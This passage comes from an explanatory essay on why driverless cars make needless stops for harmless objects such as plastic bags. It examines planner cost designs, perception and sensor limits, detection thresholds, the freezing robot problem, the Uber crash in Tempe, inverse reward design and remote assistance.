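The correct-label test replays a stop in simulation, replaces the label perception gave the object with the true one, and checks whether the car still stops. For several published designs, whether the car would still stop can be worked out from the formula without a simulation.

| Design | What a contact costs | Does the label "plastic bag" change it? |
|---|---|---|
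| Fan and colleagues, obstacle cost | One large value inside the safety buffer | No |
| Li and Yang, cone example | A fixed 10 | No |
| Vaicenavicius and colleagues, safety target | One collision, whatever the object | No |
| Censi and colleagues, rule against hitting objects | A violation of a top-ranked rule | No |
| Censi and colleagues, harm example | Energy transferred to human bodies | Yes, the cost falls to zero |

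For the four designs marked "no", better recognition would not prevent the stop as long as perception kept the bag on its list of objects. If a car with such a formula stops for a bag, that is a specification failure. But these are published formulas, some simplified for teaching, and companies don't publish the costs their robotaxis use today. The table shows that this mistake is easy to make when writing a formula, but not how often it causes stops on the street.

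Li and Yang propose judging a perception error by how it changes the planner's comparison of actions, and ignoring any part of the error that leaves the comparison unchanged. This is a sensible way to set priorities. But if the rule penalises every contact equally, mistaking a bag for a rock of the same size and position doesn't change the comparison, so it doesn't count as an error. Engineers who measured perception this way would see no benefit in teaching it to recognise bags, and without that ability they couldn't safely narrow the rule. Each improvement can therefore look pointless until the other is made, which complicates the common view that engineers will narrow the rule once recognition improves.

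If the car drives on when given the correct label, the rule passes the test, but that doesn't prove perception was at fault. The engineers need to repeat the test with the probabilities that perception originally reported and with penalties that reflect harm. If the planner still brakes, the stop was a reasonable response to uncertainty about the object. If it drives on, the original penalties were too cautious for the evidence the car had.

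This second run relies on the reported probabilities being accurate. If perception assigns objects a 5 per cent chance of being rocks, about 5 in 100 of them should be rocks. If only 1 in 10,000 is, perception caused the stop by overestimating the danger, and the planner responded correctly to the number it received. A single stop can't show whether a probability was right, so engineers have to collect many such cases to find out.

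### Is it right to treat the unknown as solid?

Many planners treat any object they can't identify as solid. The best argument for this comes from the break-even calculation. If braking is worthwhile at a one in a million chance that the object is a person, the perception system would need extremely strong evidence that an unidentified shape is harmless before the car could safely drive over it. The car can also recover easily from a false alarm by speeding up again. Bühler and colleagues note that missed detections are hard to recover from, because a planner can't respond to an object missing from its input.

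This argument is hard to fault for the first second or two after an unknown object appears. But it only justifies a rule for when the car is unsure about an object, and several kinds of needless stop have other causes.

Once the car is 99.999 per cent sure that an object is a bag, the remaining doubt can justify braking only if the object might be a person. If it might instead be a rock, the invented penalties give that risk an expected penalty of only 0.05, far below the penalty for braking.

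It also gives little support for a long wait. A brief stop causes a limited delay, but when a car blocks a lane, the delay to it and the drivers behind it grows every minute. Creeping forward reduces the possible harm from a collision, because energy falls with the square of speed. At 5 km/h, the 5-kilogram rock has less than 5 joules relative to the car instead of 480. Driving over a person at that speed could still be fatal, so the car must first rule out that the object is a person. If the only remaining question is whether it is a bag or a small rock, creeping forward soon becomes better than waiting.

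Even when the car is unsure what an object is, it should consider the traffic behind it before deciding how hard to brake. The risk of a rear-end crash changes from moment to moment, and the car's sensors can detect following vehicles. If the car brakes equally hard for an unknown object on an empty road and in front of a tailgating van, it isn't using information it already has.

Finally, designers cause some of the doubt themselves if their list of object types has no entry for litter. They may have good reasons to keep the list short, since each new type needs training examples and creates new ways to misclassify objects.

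## Telling harmless objects from dangerous ones

Even if the designers add "plastic bag" to the list of object types and set a low penalty for hitting one, the car still has to work out whether the object ahead is a bag and whether the bag is empty. It can't weigh an object before touching it, so its software has to infer weight and hardness from shape, appearance, radar echoes and movement.

### What the sensors measure

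Lidar measures where surfaces are. Waymo (2021) claims that its lidar captures the size and distance of objects up to 300 metres away in any light, but gives no error rates. Small objects return few laser points. If a lidar's beams are a tenth of a degree apart, neighbouring beams land about 7 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so a bag 30 centimetres wide and 20 high returns about 12 points per sweep at that distance and about 50 at 20 metres. That is enough for a rough outline, but an inflated bag and a rock of the same size can have much the same outline.

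Radar helps a little. Thin plastic lets most radio waves through, so a bag should return a weak echo. But a piece of dry wood might also return a weak echo, and an empty drinks can, which would hardly harm a car, returns a stronger one than either. Danny Atsmon, who runs the simulator company Cognata, said in MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types* that "radar senses mainly metal", which is too strong, since Waymo also uses radar to track pedestrians. According to Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*, radar isn't accurate enough to distinguish an old tyre from a living animal.

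Cameras are the best source for the label "plastic bag" because they record colour, folds, printing and shine. The label comes with a probability, which can change sharply from one video frame to the next. A University of York page on machine-learning safety describes a network that rates an object 83 per cent likely to be a pedestrian in one frame and 26 per cent in the next, although a person would see no difference between the two frames. These figures are only illustrative. Averaging over several frames smooths out such jumps, but it takes time.

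Movement is the car's best clue to an object's weight. If a 10-gram bag presents a tenth of a square metre to the wind, a breeze of 5 metres per second pushes on it with about 1.5 newtons, some fifteen times its weight, and it takes off. The same breeze pushes on a 5-kilogram rock with less than 1 per cent of the rock's weight. An object that speeds up with each gust, lifts off the road and changes shape as it goes is almost certainly light. On a still day, the wake of the car in front can move light objects in the same way.

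A lack of movement is much weaker evidence. A bag that lies still may be wet, sheltered from the wind or caught on something, or it may have a brick in it. It can also keep a car stopped indefinitely.

### What may be inside the bag

The terms "plastic bag" and "foam cooler" don't tell us what is inside the object. Sayan Mitra, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argued in Popular Science that if a small foam cooler falls off a truck and another car is close behind, braking hard for it could cause a pile-up. That is good advice if the cooler is empty, but a full one has the same shape and colour and may weigh ten kilograms.

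Sensors can pick up some clues to what a bag holds. A loaded bag sags, and its lower part stays put while the handles flap. Metal inside it may give a radar echo, since the plastic barely blocks the signal. But a brick in a stiff bag could show none of these signs, and then the car can only rely on how often bags on the road contain something solid.

At the invented prices used earlier, the break-even chance for a rock in ordinary traffic was 0.21 per cent, or about 1 in 480. If a smaller share of bags hold something as damaging as the rock, a car should drive on when it is certain that the object is a bag and that nobody is in danger. Engineers would have to measure this share on the road, for instance by recording what happens when other vehicles drive over bags, because better cameras can't supply it. It may well differ between a windy shopping street and a motorway where bags fall off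 lorries.

A car can correctly identify a bag and still have good reason to slow down, because it can't detect what is inside. This is not really a recognition failure, since a human driver looking at the same bag wouldn't know what was in it either.

### Pictures mistaken for people

Other needless stops are recognition errors. In 2017 MIT Technology Review published a photograph of a van with pictures of cyclists on its back. Image-recognition software using an ordinary camera had mistaken the pictures for real cyclists. Researchers at Cognata, which builds simulators where carmakers can practise on such cases, identified the mistake. The article doesn't describe any car braking for the van on a road.

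In a similar story from 2026, John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at York who advises the British government on driverless vehicles, described a car that made an emergency stop beside a bus. The car's software had mistaken the actors in a life-size film advertisement on the bus for people standing in the road. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* repeats, at third hand, his remark to the Daily Telegraph: "To an AI, it was human beings".

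It is not known which company's car it was. The Guessing Headlights headline attributes the stop to Waymo, but the article notes that McDermid named no company and didn't say when the stop happened. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which credits the Telegraph, doesn't name a maker. Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc*, a Romanian report that cites the Express and places the stop in London, doesn't name one either. McDermid reportedly made his comments at the Science Media Centre, which arranges briefings for journalists. The centre's *Driverless taxis coming to London* lists him as a speaker but doesn't mention the advertisement. The advertised film, *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, came out in 2015, before Waymo had that name. If the advertisement was new at the time, the car was an early prototype, and the story is poor evidence about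 the taxis now arriving in London.

If the stop happened as McDermid described it, the planner's rule of braking for people in the car's way was sound, and the error was in labeling a picture on a bus as people. With the correct label, the car would have driven on unless the bus itself was in the way.

This kind of error also has a fairly direct remedy in lidar, which can detect that a printed actor is flat against the side of a bus. Waymo gives a similar example, in which a camera detects a stop sign and lidar helps the software identify it as a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. More sensors help less with a bag, because the missing information is its weight, which none of them measures.

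### Objects that are not on the list

A conventional detector learns from thousands of labelled examples of each type of object. It then estimates how likely a new object is to belong to each type. An object that belongs to none of them may get low scores for every type, and the detector can then overlook it. It may instead get a high score for a type it resembles.

Adding a type called "debris" is difficult. In *HazardNet*, a project involving the chipmaker Nvidia, Choe, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that debris rarely appears in recorded driving and can be anything from a very small brick to a large fallen tree. They pasted computer models of unusual objects into real road images and trained a network on the results. They report that it detected real debris accurately. But a carrier bag lying in the road is also debris, so a detector like this can help the car notice the bag without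 helping it decide whether to stop.

Another approach is to model the road and flag whatever doesn't fit. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues did this at the carmaker Daimler in *Lost and Found* (2016), using two cameras mounted 21 centimetres apart. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the closer the object, the larger the shift. For each small patch of one image, the software tests whether the patch belongs to a roughly level surface, like a road, or a roughly upright one, like the side of a box. It calculates how the patch should look from the other camera in each case and compares both predictions with the real image. If the upright surface fits better by more than a set margin, the software reports an obstacle.

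This method needs no list of object types, so it can find objects nobody anticipated. Pinggera and colleagues report that it detected objects as low as 5 centimetres from 20 metres away, with a low rate of false alarms, while running up to 20 times a second. At that distance, 5 centimetres covers about six pixels. A car travelling at 13 metres per second could still stop for such an object, but it would have to brake hard.

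Lidar can support a similar test. *Detecting Unsigned Physical Road Incidents from Driver-View Images* (2020) describes earlier work that defined the driving surface and looked for points that stood out from it, without classifying the object or distinguishing debris from ordinary cars.

Anomaly segmentation relies on appearance instead, marking pixels that don't look like road or any other familiar type. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) removes patches of road from an image, fills the holes to match their surroundings, and uses a second network to detect differences from the original. The difference is large where an object was erased and small where there was only road. The paper limits the search to the drivable area on the grounds that obstacles there are the ones that endanger the vehicle. However, a harmless sheet of newspaper in the lane would also be in that area.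 Pinggera and colleagues had already noted that a method based on the road's usual appearance also reacts to harmless flat objects.

Pinggera and colleagues published their recordings as a dataset, also called Lost and Found, which contains 2,104 labelled frames from 112 video sequences. Its 37 kinds of obstacle include a wooden pallet and a football, and nine of the objects in the test set are not in the training set. The researchers write that size and material determine how hazardous an object is, but their scoring uses only height and leaves out some very flat objects, under 5 centimetres, as non-hazardous. Under this rule, an inflated bag would count as an obstacle, while a low plank with nails in it might not.

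Later datasets made unusual objects harder to find. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes SegmentMeIfYouCan as a benchmark of uncommon, ambiguous or visually subtle obstacles. COOOL (Challenge Of Out-Of-Label) uses real dashcam video with hazards such as animals, debris and smoke, many of them distant or blurred. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) extends anomaly segmentation to lidar. All of them mainly test whether a system can find the unusual object, and put much less weight on whether the object matters. That is reasonable for research into missed hazards, but it makes a high score weak evidence that a car will avoid needless stops.

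A better detector can make needless stops more common. The planner in Autoware, an open-source driving system, stops for any obstacle in the vehicle's path, not just for cars, according to *MirrorGuard* (2026). If the perception software misses a plastic bag, the car drives over it harmlessly, but if an upgrade enables the software to detect the bag, the car stops. Both the detector and the planner are working as designed, and the extra stops come from the rule that the car must stop for any obstacle detected in its path.

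Some engineers deliberately avoid basing driving decisions on what an obstacle is. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025), whose test case appears to be a rail vehicle, argues that machine-learning classifiers aren't yet ready for licensing, so decisions should depend on whether an obstacle is present. Its test obstacles are therefore plain cubes with edges from half a metre to three metres. This rule makes sense for large objects on a railway, but it would make a car stop constantly on a street full of litter.

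### Can the car drive over it?

Researchers who build off-road robots have to work out which objects a robot can drive over or through, because a robot that avoided every plant could never leave the track. They call this traversability. *Verti-Arena* (2025), which describes an indoor test course, notes that whether something is an obstacle depends on the vehicle. A branch that a truck could cross safely might damage a low car, so a label such as "small branch" isn't enough to decide whether a particular vehicle should stop.

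*STONE Dataset* (2026) shows why labels also fail within a single scene. In one image, it marks plants on the ground as safe to drive over but a roadside bush as unsafe, though both are vegetation. Existing networks did poorly at telling such areas apart. They were scored on the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the total area the two covered together, so 100 per cent is perfect. One lidar-based network scored 55.2 per cent for ground the robot couldn't cross, but only 21.1 per cent for ground it could. A camera-based network scored 35.5 and 16.9 per cent. The dataset's creators ran these networks as baselines, so the figures are at least not developers' claims about their own product. However, a low score can come from calling safe ground dangerous or dangerous ground safe, and the figures don't separate these errors.

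Another option is to predict damage. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly ignored damage to the vehicle or estimated it from simple rules, such as how abruptly the ground rises. The study used a detailed driving simulator to record how far each part of a tyre squashed in towards the wheel. Its measure is 1 for an undeformed tyre and 0 for one pressed flat against the rim, and it stands in for the chance of a puncture or a broken axle. A bag would barely lower the value, unlike a rock. This is close to the harm measure a planner needs, although it comes from simulated off-road driving and doesn't cover harm to a person or an animal in the way.

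Other groups try to estimate weight from images. In *SiPhy*, Le, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe software that guesses an object's materials from a single photograph, estimates its thickness and volume, and calculates its mass and stiffness from those. Based on their own comparisons, they claim the best results of any single-image method on three collections of objects, and an improvement of up to 93 per cent over an earlier system on one measure of mass. The method wasn't built for objects seen from a moving car.

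Results from robot arms are less encouraging. *PhysQuantAgent* (2026) concludes that current vision-language models, which combine image analysis with a language model, can't judge mass reliably, although adding outlines, scale and cross-sections to the image helps. In *PhysCaP* (2026), a model working from an image alone was wrong by 152 grams on average across five small reference objects. When the model was also given the object's name and the force on the robot's joints during the lift, the average error fell only to 135 grams. This was not a significant improvement, even though the joint forces amounted to a reading from a scale.

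An error of 150 grams would matter little on the road. At 50 km/h it corresponds to about 14 joules, compared with 480 for the 5-kilogram rock. But an average over five items on a bench does not measure the risk of rare, large errors. A bag with a brick in it would cause such an error, because an estimate based on visible material will give the weight of the plastic.

### Asking a language model

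People can usually recognize a piece of litter even if they have never seen that particular item before. Vision-language models have learned a great deal of general knowledge from text and images on the web. *2COOOL* (2025), the announcement of a workshop on unlisted hazards, suggests that the models could use this knowledge to identify objects that aren't in any driving dataset.

Someone still has to tell the model what counts as a hazard. The system in *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) instructs a model to look for hazards or anomalies, which may be an animal, a person, "debris or anything that is blocking the road". This plain-English instruction is again too broad, because it also covers a plastic bag. A second model then ranks the results from most to least hazardous. It might rank the bag last, but the bag would still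 be listed as a hazard, and it might be the only one on the list.

*Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes how robotic systems that regularly ask a model to list everything that might go wrong take detours around objects that look dangerous but pose no threat to that particular robot.

Training data can also encourage false alarms. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a model on 1,000 road images, each marked with a single hazard point and a written reason. They report that it was clearly better than other models at picking the right area. But if every image contains a hazard, the model gets no practice at recognising when there isn't one. *Safety4DM* (2026) introduces RoadRisk, a set of 6,000 images of normal, flooded, snowy and obstructed roads, some of them from Lost and Found. Annotators gave each image a risk level, and the researchers kept the levels evenly balanced,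 whereas real roads are clear most of the time. A model that raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of clear images would look good on a balanced test, but if it checked one image a second on a clear road, it would raise about 36 false alarms an hour.

The rating scale in *Drive-P2D* (2026) comes closer to what a planner needs. Two annotators rated each scene from 1 to 5, based on how likely a collision was and how bad it would be. An object that could do no damage should therefore lower the score. But the rating applies to the whole scene, so it doesn't show which object worried the annotators.

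| Dataset | Size | What people labelled | How a bag in the road would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2,104 frames | Obstacles and free space | As an obstacle, unless very flat |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 images | One hazard point per image | As the hazard, or not at all |
| RoadRisk | 6,000 images | Road condition and risk level | Within the risk level of the whole image |
| Drive-P2D | 1,295 images | Scene risk from 1 to 5 | Within the rating of the whole scene |

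Models also report things that aren't there. *DriveRX* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, identified a road barrier where none was clearly visible. The developers of a competing model picked this example, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs, and newer models may do better.

The most detailed evidence on false alarms comes from construction sites. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model could judge from an image if someone was in danger of being struck. The model raised 263 false alarms on images in which the relevant objects were far apart. The researchers examined the model's internal signals to find where each judgement went wrong. In 154 cases (58.6 per cent), the signals correctly represented both the objects and the distance between them, but the model still reported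 a hazard. Only 22 false alarms (8.4 per cent) began with a failure to perceive the objects. The researchers' explanation is that associations between things that often appear together in training data can outweigh what the image shows.

If driving models behave the same way, some needless stops will be hard to classify as failures of either specification or recognition. The model would contain the information needed for the right answer, and nobody would have written a rule telling it to give the wrong one. The correct-label test wouldn't isolate the fault, because the label would already be right. But this result comes from one model on one kind of task, and nobody has yet shown the same pattern for litter on a road.

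Language models may also respond too slowly. *Vision and Language* warns that they can be too slow or too expensive to run as often as a real-time planner does. *From Cloud to Edge* (2026), a paper on pothole warnings, adds that nearly all the strong results depend on very large or remotely hosted models, while a vehicle needs an answer from its own computer within a predictable time. In the example of the bag 40 metres ahead, the car travels 26 metres during a two-second wait for an answer and can then stop only by braking hard. A slow model would be much more useful to a car that has already stopped behind a motionless bag, since a few more seconds would make no difference. *From Cloud to Edge* also notes that few driving models use measured properties of the specific hazard. Giving the model the object's height, speed and radar echo along with the picture would be an obvious improvement.

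### Moving the threshold

Whatever method produces the estimate, someone has to decide how much evidence of danger should make the car brake. For example, a classifier might score each object from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be solid. On a hypothetical test route, the car encounters 1,000 empty bags and 10 rocks. The results below are invented.

| Setting | Needless stops for bags | Rocks missed | Share of objects handled correctly |
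|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at a score of 0.1 or more | 200 of 1,000 | 1 of 10 | 80.1% |
| Brake at a score of 0.6 or more | 20 of 1,000 | 4 of 10 | 97.6% |

Raising the threshold removes 180 needless stops and adds three missed rocks. The classifier gives every object the same score as before, and the engineers have only moved the line between braking and driving on. A company could accurately announce that it had cut needless stops by 90 per cent, and a critic could reply, just as accurately, that its cars now missed four times as many rocks.

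The last column does not reliably show which setting is better. A car that never braked for anything would handle 99 per cent of the objects correctly, because 1,000 of the 1,010 are bags. At the invented prices for braking and for hitting a rock in ordinary traffic, the lower threshold is better, with a total of about 7,200 against 20,300 for the higher one, even though 200 of the 209 stops it causes are needless. A large share of needless stops therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, because even a sensible setting produces mostly false alarms when real hazards are rare and expensive to hit.

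*HALO* (2025), a study of driverless racing cars, describes the same trade-off. A middle setting for obstacle detection makes both false and missed detections rarer than at the extremes, but either can still occur. Even a false detection that lasts a fraction of a second may make a racing car swerve.

Both kinds of error become less common only when the scores get better at separating bags from rocks, and higher confidence doesn't guarantee that. *MirrorGuard* deals with mirrors that reflect laser pulses and create phantom objects in lidar data. On real recordings, a standard detector labelled one phantom a car with a score as high as 0.705, while the real objects it detected had a median score of 0.70. A threshold high enough to reject that phantom would also have rejected about half of the real objects. The researchers instead filtered the laser points using evidence about the reflection.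 This reduced the phantom from an average of 9.8 cells to 2.0 in the software's map of occupied space. The detector still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had found before. These are the developers' own results, though they include the 21 real objects the detector missed after filtering.

To tell whether a bag is harmless, a self-driving car would need extra evidence from the bag's movement in a gust of wind, a radar echo from something inside it, or a closer look, which would leave less distance to brake.

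## Choosing an action when the car cannot tell

A driverless car often has to act before it has enough evidence to tell an empty bag from something solid. It can slow down and look again, steer round the object, hold its course while it checks, ask a person, or stop. The first three options need distance, and within a second or two the car may be too close to the object for any of them. Asking a person or stopping takes time, and most of that delay falls on other people.

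### Slowing down to look again

Human drivers tend to slow down when they see something odd in the road. Brad Templeton (2018), in *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, recommends that driverless cars also slow a bit and keep evaluating when the software isn't fully certain that it can ignore an object.

Slowing gently to get a better look at an object works only if the object is far enough away. A car at 50 km/h that slows at 1.5 metres per second squared travels about 25 metres in two seconds and is still doing 39 km/h. If the object then turns out to be solid, braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 8 or 9 metres, so the car needs about 33 metres in all. Full braking from the start would have taken about 14 metres, nearly 20 metres less.

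The same arithmetic gives the longest look a car can afford, leaving out reaction time:

| Distance at which the car detects the object | Longest gentle look that still lets it stop short |
|---|---|
| 14 m | None |
| 20 m | 0.6 seconds |
| 30 m | 1.6 seconds |
| 40 m | 2.8 seconds |

Half a second of delay in the computer and brakes would add about 7 metres to each distance in the left-hand column.

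When the car detects the object early, it can slow gently and collect much more data while losing little time. If it starts slowing 40 metres from the object, it is 15 metres away after two seconds. At that distance, the lidar in the earlier example would return about 85 points from the bag instead of 12, and the software would also have two more seconds of data on how the bag moves in the wind. If the bag proves harmless, the car speeds up again and has lost less than half a second.

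The same behaviour is dangerous when the car detects an object late. A car that detects a rock at 20 metres and begins a two-second look hits it after 1.6 seconds, at more than 40 km/h. At that range the car has to brake hard first and release the brakes if the object turns out to be a bag, which brings back the risk of being hit from behind. It can avoid this choice by driving more slowly where litter is common. From 30 km/h, the two-second look and the stop after it take only 16 metres.

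### Steering round it, and the freezing robot

A car at 50 km/h needs about 34 metres to steer 1.5 metres sideways at a comfortable acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, roughly as much as it needs to slow, look and stop. At an uncomfortable 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 20 metres, which is still more than full braking takes. The car also has to be sure that the space beside the object is free, and, as the earlier example showed, a sudden swerve requires much stronger evidence of danger than braking does. Steering therefore suits objects that the car detects early and can pass within its own lane.

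Sometimes the planner finds no acceptable path. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a paper on robots that move through crowds. Such a robot predicts where each person might walk and avoids every place that person could be. The further ahead it predicts, the larger those areas grow. In a dense enough crowd they cover every route, so the robot stands still or makes pointless detours, even though a person would walk through without trouble.

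Uncertainty about where a single bag will go can leave a car with no way past it. Suppose the standard deviation of the bag's predicted sideways position grows by half a metre for every second of forecast, and the planner avoids everything within two standard deviations. If the car will reach the bag in three seconds, the planner rules out a band 6 metres wide. The centre of a car 2 metres wide must also stay a metre clear of the band on each side, which widens the excluded area to 8 metres. A road with two 3.5-metre lanes is 7 metres across, so a bag 30 centimetres wide blocks the whole road.

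Slowing down makes this worse, because a slower car takes longer to reach the bag and so has to forecast further ahead. With the bag 20 metres away, a car travelling at 10 metres per second rules out a 4-metre band, while a car travelling at 4 metres per second rules out a 10-metre band.

Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts of each person's movements would not be enough. People in a crowd make room for one another, so the planner should forecast the robot's movements and theirs together. This approach suits crowds but doesn't help with litter, because a bag won't make room for a car. A planner that allows for what the car will learn on the way would help. The car will get new sensor data many times a second and can brake later if it has to, but the 10-metre band is based on the assumption that it must commit now to a path and follow it blindly for five seconds.

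This kind of stop is partly a reasonable response to real uncertainty about where the bag will go. But an engineer chose the two-standard-deviation margin, and it applies to the bag only because the planner counts touching a bag as a collision.

### Waiting to confirm: the Uber crash in Tempe

A planner can also briefly delay braking while the software checks whether the hazard is real. Uber's test cars did this in 2018.

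At 9.58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. In its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had done. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman.

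| Seconds before impact | Type the software assigned | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
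| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software failed to forecast her path for two reasons that made each other worse. First, whenever it changed the object's type, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it treated the object as stationary. Second, when the type stayed the same for long enough, the software assigned the object a goal based on that type, which for vehicles and bicycles was to follow their lane. The software did not predict in either case that she would cross the road.

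The software had no such goal for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. It could predict a pedestrian's path from measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did for her. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The changing labels were a recognition failure, but discarding the history and leaving out people who cross mid-block were design choices. A forecast that kept her earlier positions would have shown something moving steadily into the car's lane, whatever its type.

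The planner selected a path to the right of the object 1.5 seconds before the collision. Three-tenths of a second later, that path was no longer possible, and only an emergency manoeuvre could have prevented the collision. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

In an emergency, Uber's software held back the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this action suppression. It told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The company had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In the preceding 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle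 hit the car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't give the reasons.

If the hazard was still there after the one-second wait, the car would brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car moving at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

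The delay made the crash worse but probably didn't cause it, and it mattered less than the four seconds of wrong forecasts that came before. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 26 metres to stop at its maximum braking. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up would have reduced the impact speed only to around 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted afterwards, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

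The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators contributed. The NTSB also found that Uber raised the risk by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable and by switching off Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it.

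Uber then removed action suppression, let braking build up four times as fast, kept an object's history when its type changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This is Uber's own account of cars limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and it made several changes at once. Still, the result suggests that better tracking can remove some of the false alarms that make engineers want a delay. Uber also replayed the crash data through newer software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

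### The leak about plastic bags

Some accounts of this crash blame a setting for plastic bags. They go back to a May 2018 report in the newsletter The Information, which quoted unnamed people with knowledge of Uber's inquiry. According to the passage Templeton reproduces, Uber's software could ignore "false positives", such as a plastic bag floating over a road, and Uber executives believed the company had gone too far in tuning the car to react less to such objects.

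According to the NTSB's findings, published the following year, the software treated the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object outside the car's path, and then determined that a collision was imminent. Nothing in the findings indicates that it mistook her for litter and dismissed her. The one-second delay applied to every emergency, whatever the object was.

Templeton concluded in *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* that the early stories had held up badly. One commenter argued that the leak was right in substance, because the delay was itself a way of reacting less to possible false alarms. In both the leak and the NTSB's account, Uber wanted fewer needless reactions. They differ on the mechanism, and there the NTSB has better evidence because it worked from recorded data, although Uber supplied that data. The crash is a documented case of engineers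 delaying the response to real hazards to avoid false alarms, but not of a car mistaking a person for a bag.

The same reader thought that a much shorter delay, of 100 to 300 milliseconds, could be sensible even in a car with nobody behind the wheel, because an obstacle that appears suddenly is usually a sensor error. At 50 km/h, the car travels between 1.4 and 4.2 metres in that time, compared with 14 metres in a full second. The car can also brake lightly while it checks, so that it has already lost some speed if the hazard is real.

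### Objects the designers never considered

Uber's software designers had not written a goal for someone crossing mid-block. Any list of situations will have gaps like this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a general way for a robot to allow for them. The robot treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they want, not as a definitive statement of it.

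The idea uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, design situations) × P(true reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the robot's prior belief about the true reward. The middle term is the chance that designers who wanted the true reward would have written the given reward, considering the situations they had in mind. That chance is high if the written reward produces good behaviour in those situations, whether or not it does so elsewhere.

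The paper's example is a simulated robot that crosses a map to reach a target. Its designer writes rewards with grass and dirt paths in mind, but the robot is then used on a map that also contains lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally has no reason to avoid the lava, so it may drive into it. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that the designer could have held any view of lava and still written the same reward, because the original map had none. It therefore plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around the lava.

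Suppose a company's engineers choose a car's costs with pedestrians, vehicles, cones and rocks in mind, and the car meets a new kind of bag. The engineers' costs suit the situations they planned for equally well whether touching the bag is harmless or disastrous, so the car can't tell from them which is true. In the same invented dollars as before, the car assigns a 90 per cent chance to contact costing nothing, 9 per cent to it costing 10, and 1 per cent to it costing 5,000. The expected cost is about 51, well above the 10.5 for hard braking in ordinary traffic, so the car stops. A planner that assumes the worst would stop the car even on an empty bridge with a queue behind it.

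The car would also stop for a sheet of broken glass that nobody had thought of, and stopping there would protect its tyres. The written costs contain no evidence that distinguishes the glass from the bag, so the method can't make the car stop for the glass but not the bag. If the engineers had included one bag in their design situations and let the car drive over it, a high cost for bags would have been implausible. But they would have to do this for each new kind of object that the car treats as different.

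A car using inverse reward design could identify the bag perfectly and still stop because it is uncertain what its designers would want. This differs from the freezing robot's uncertainty, which is about what will happen around it and which better sensing may help reduce. The car's stop is a reasonable response to a gap in its specification, rather than a recognition failure or blind obedience to the written rule.

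The method might not have helped in Tempe. It makes a car cautious about touching something unfamiliar, but for most of the car's approach, Uber's software predicted that the woman would stay out of the way, even when it labelled her an unknown object.

### Asking a person

If the car doesn't know what people want, the obvious remedy is to ask a person through remote assistance. Waymo says its remote staff answer questions from the cars but don't watch them continuously or drive them, and the driving system can reject their suggestions. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty at any time, working from two centres in the United States and two in the Philippines. Only a separate US team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla's remote staff can drive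 its cars at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on letters from seven American companies.

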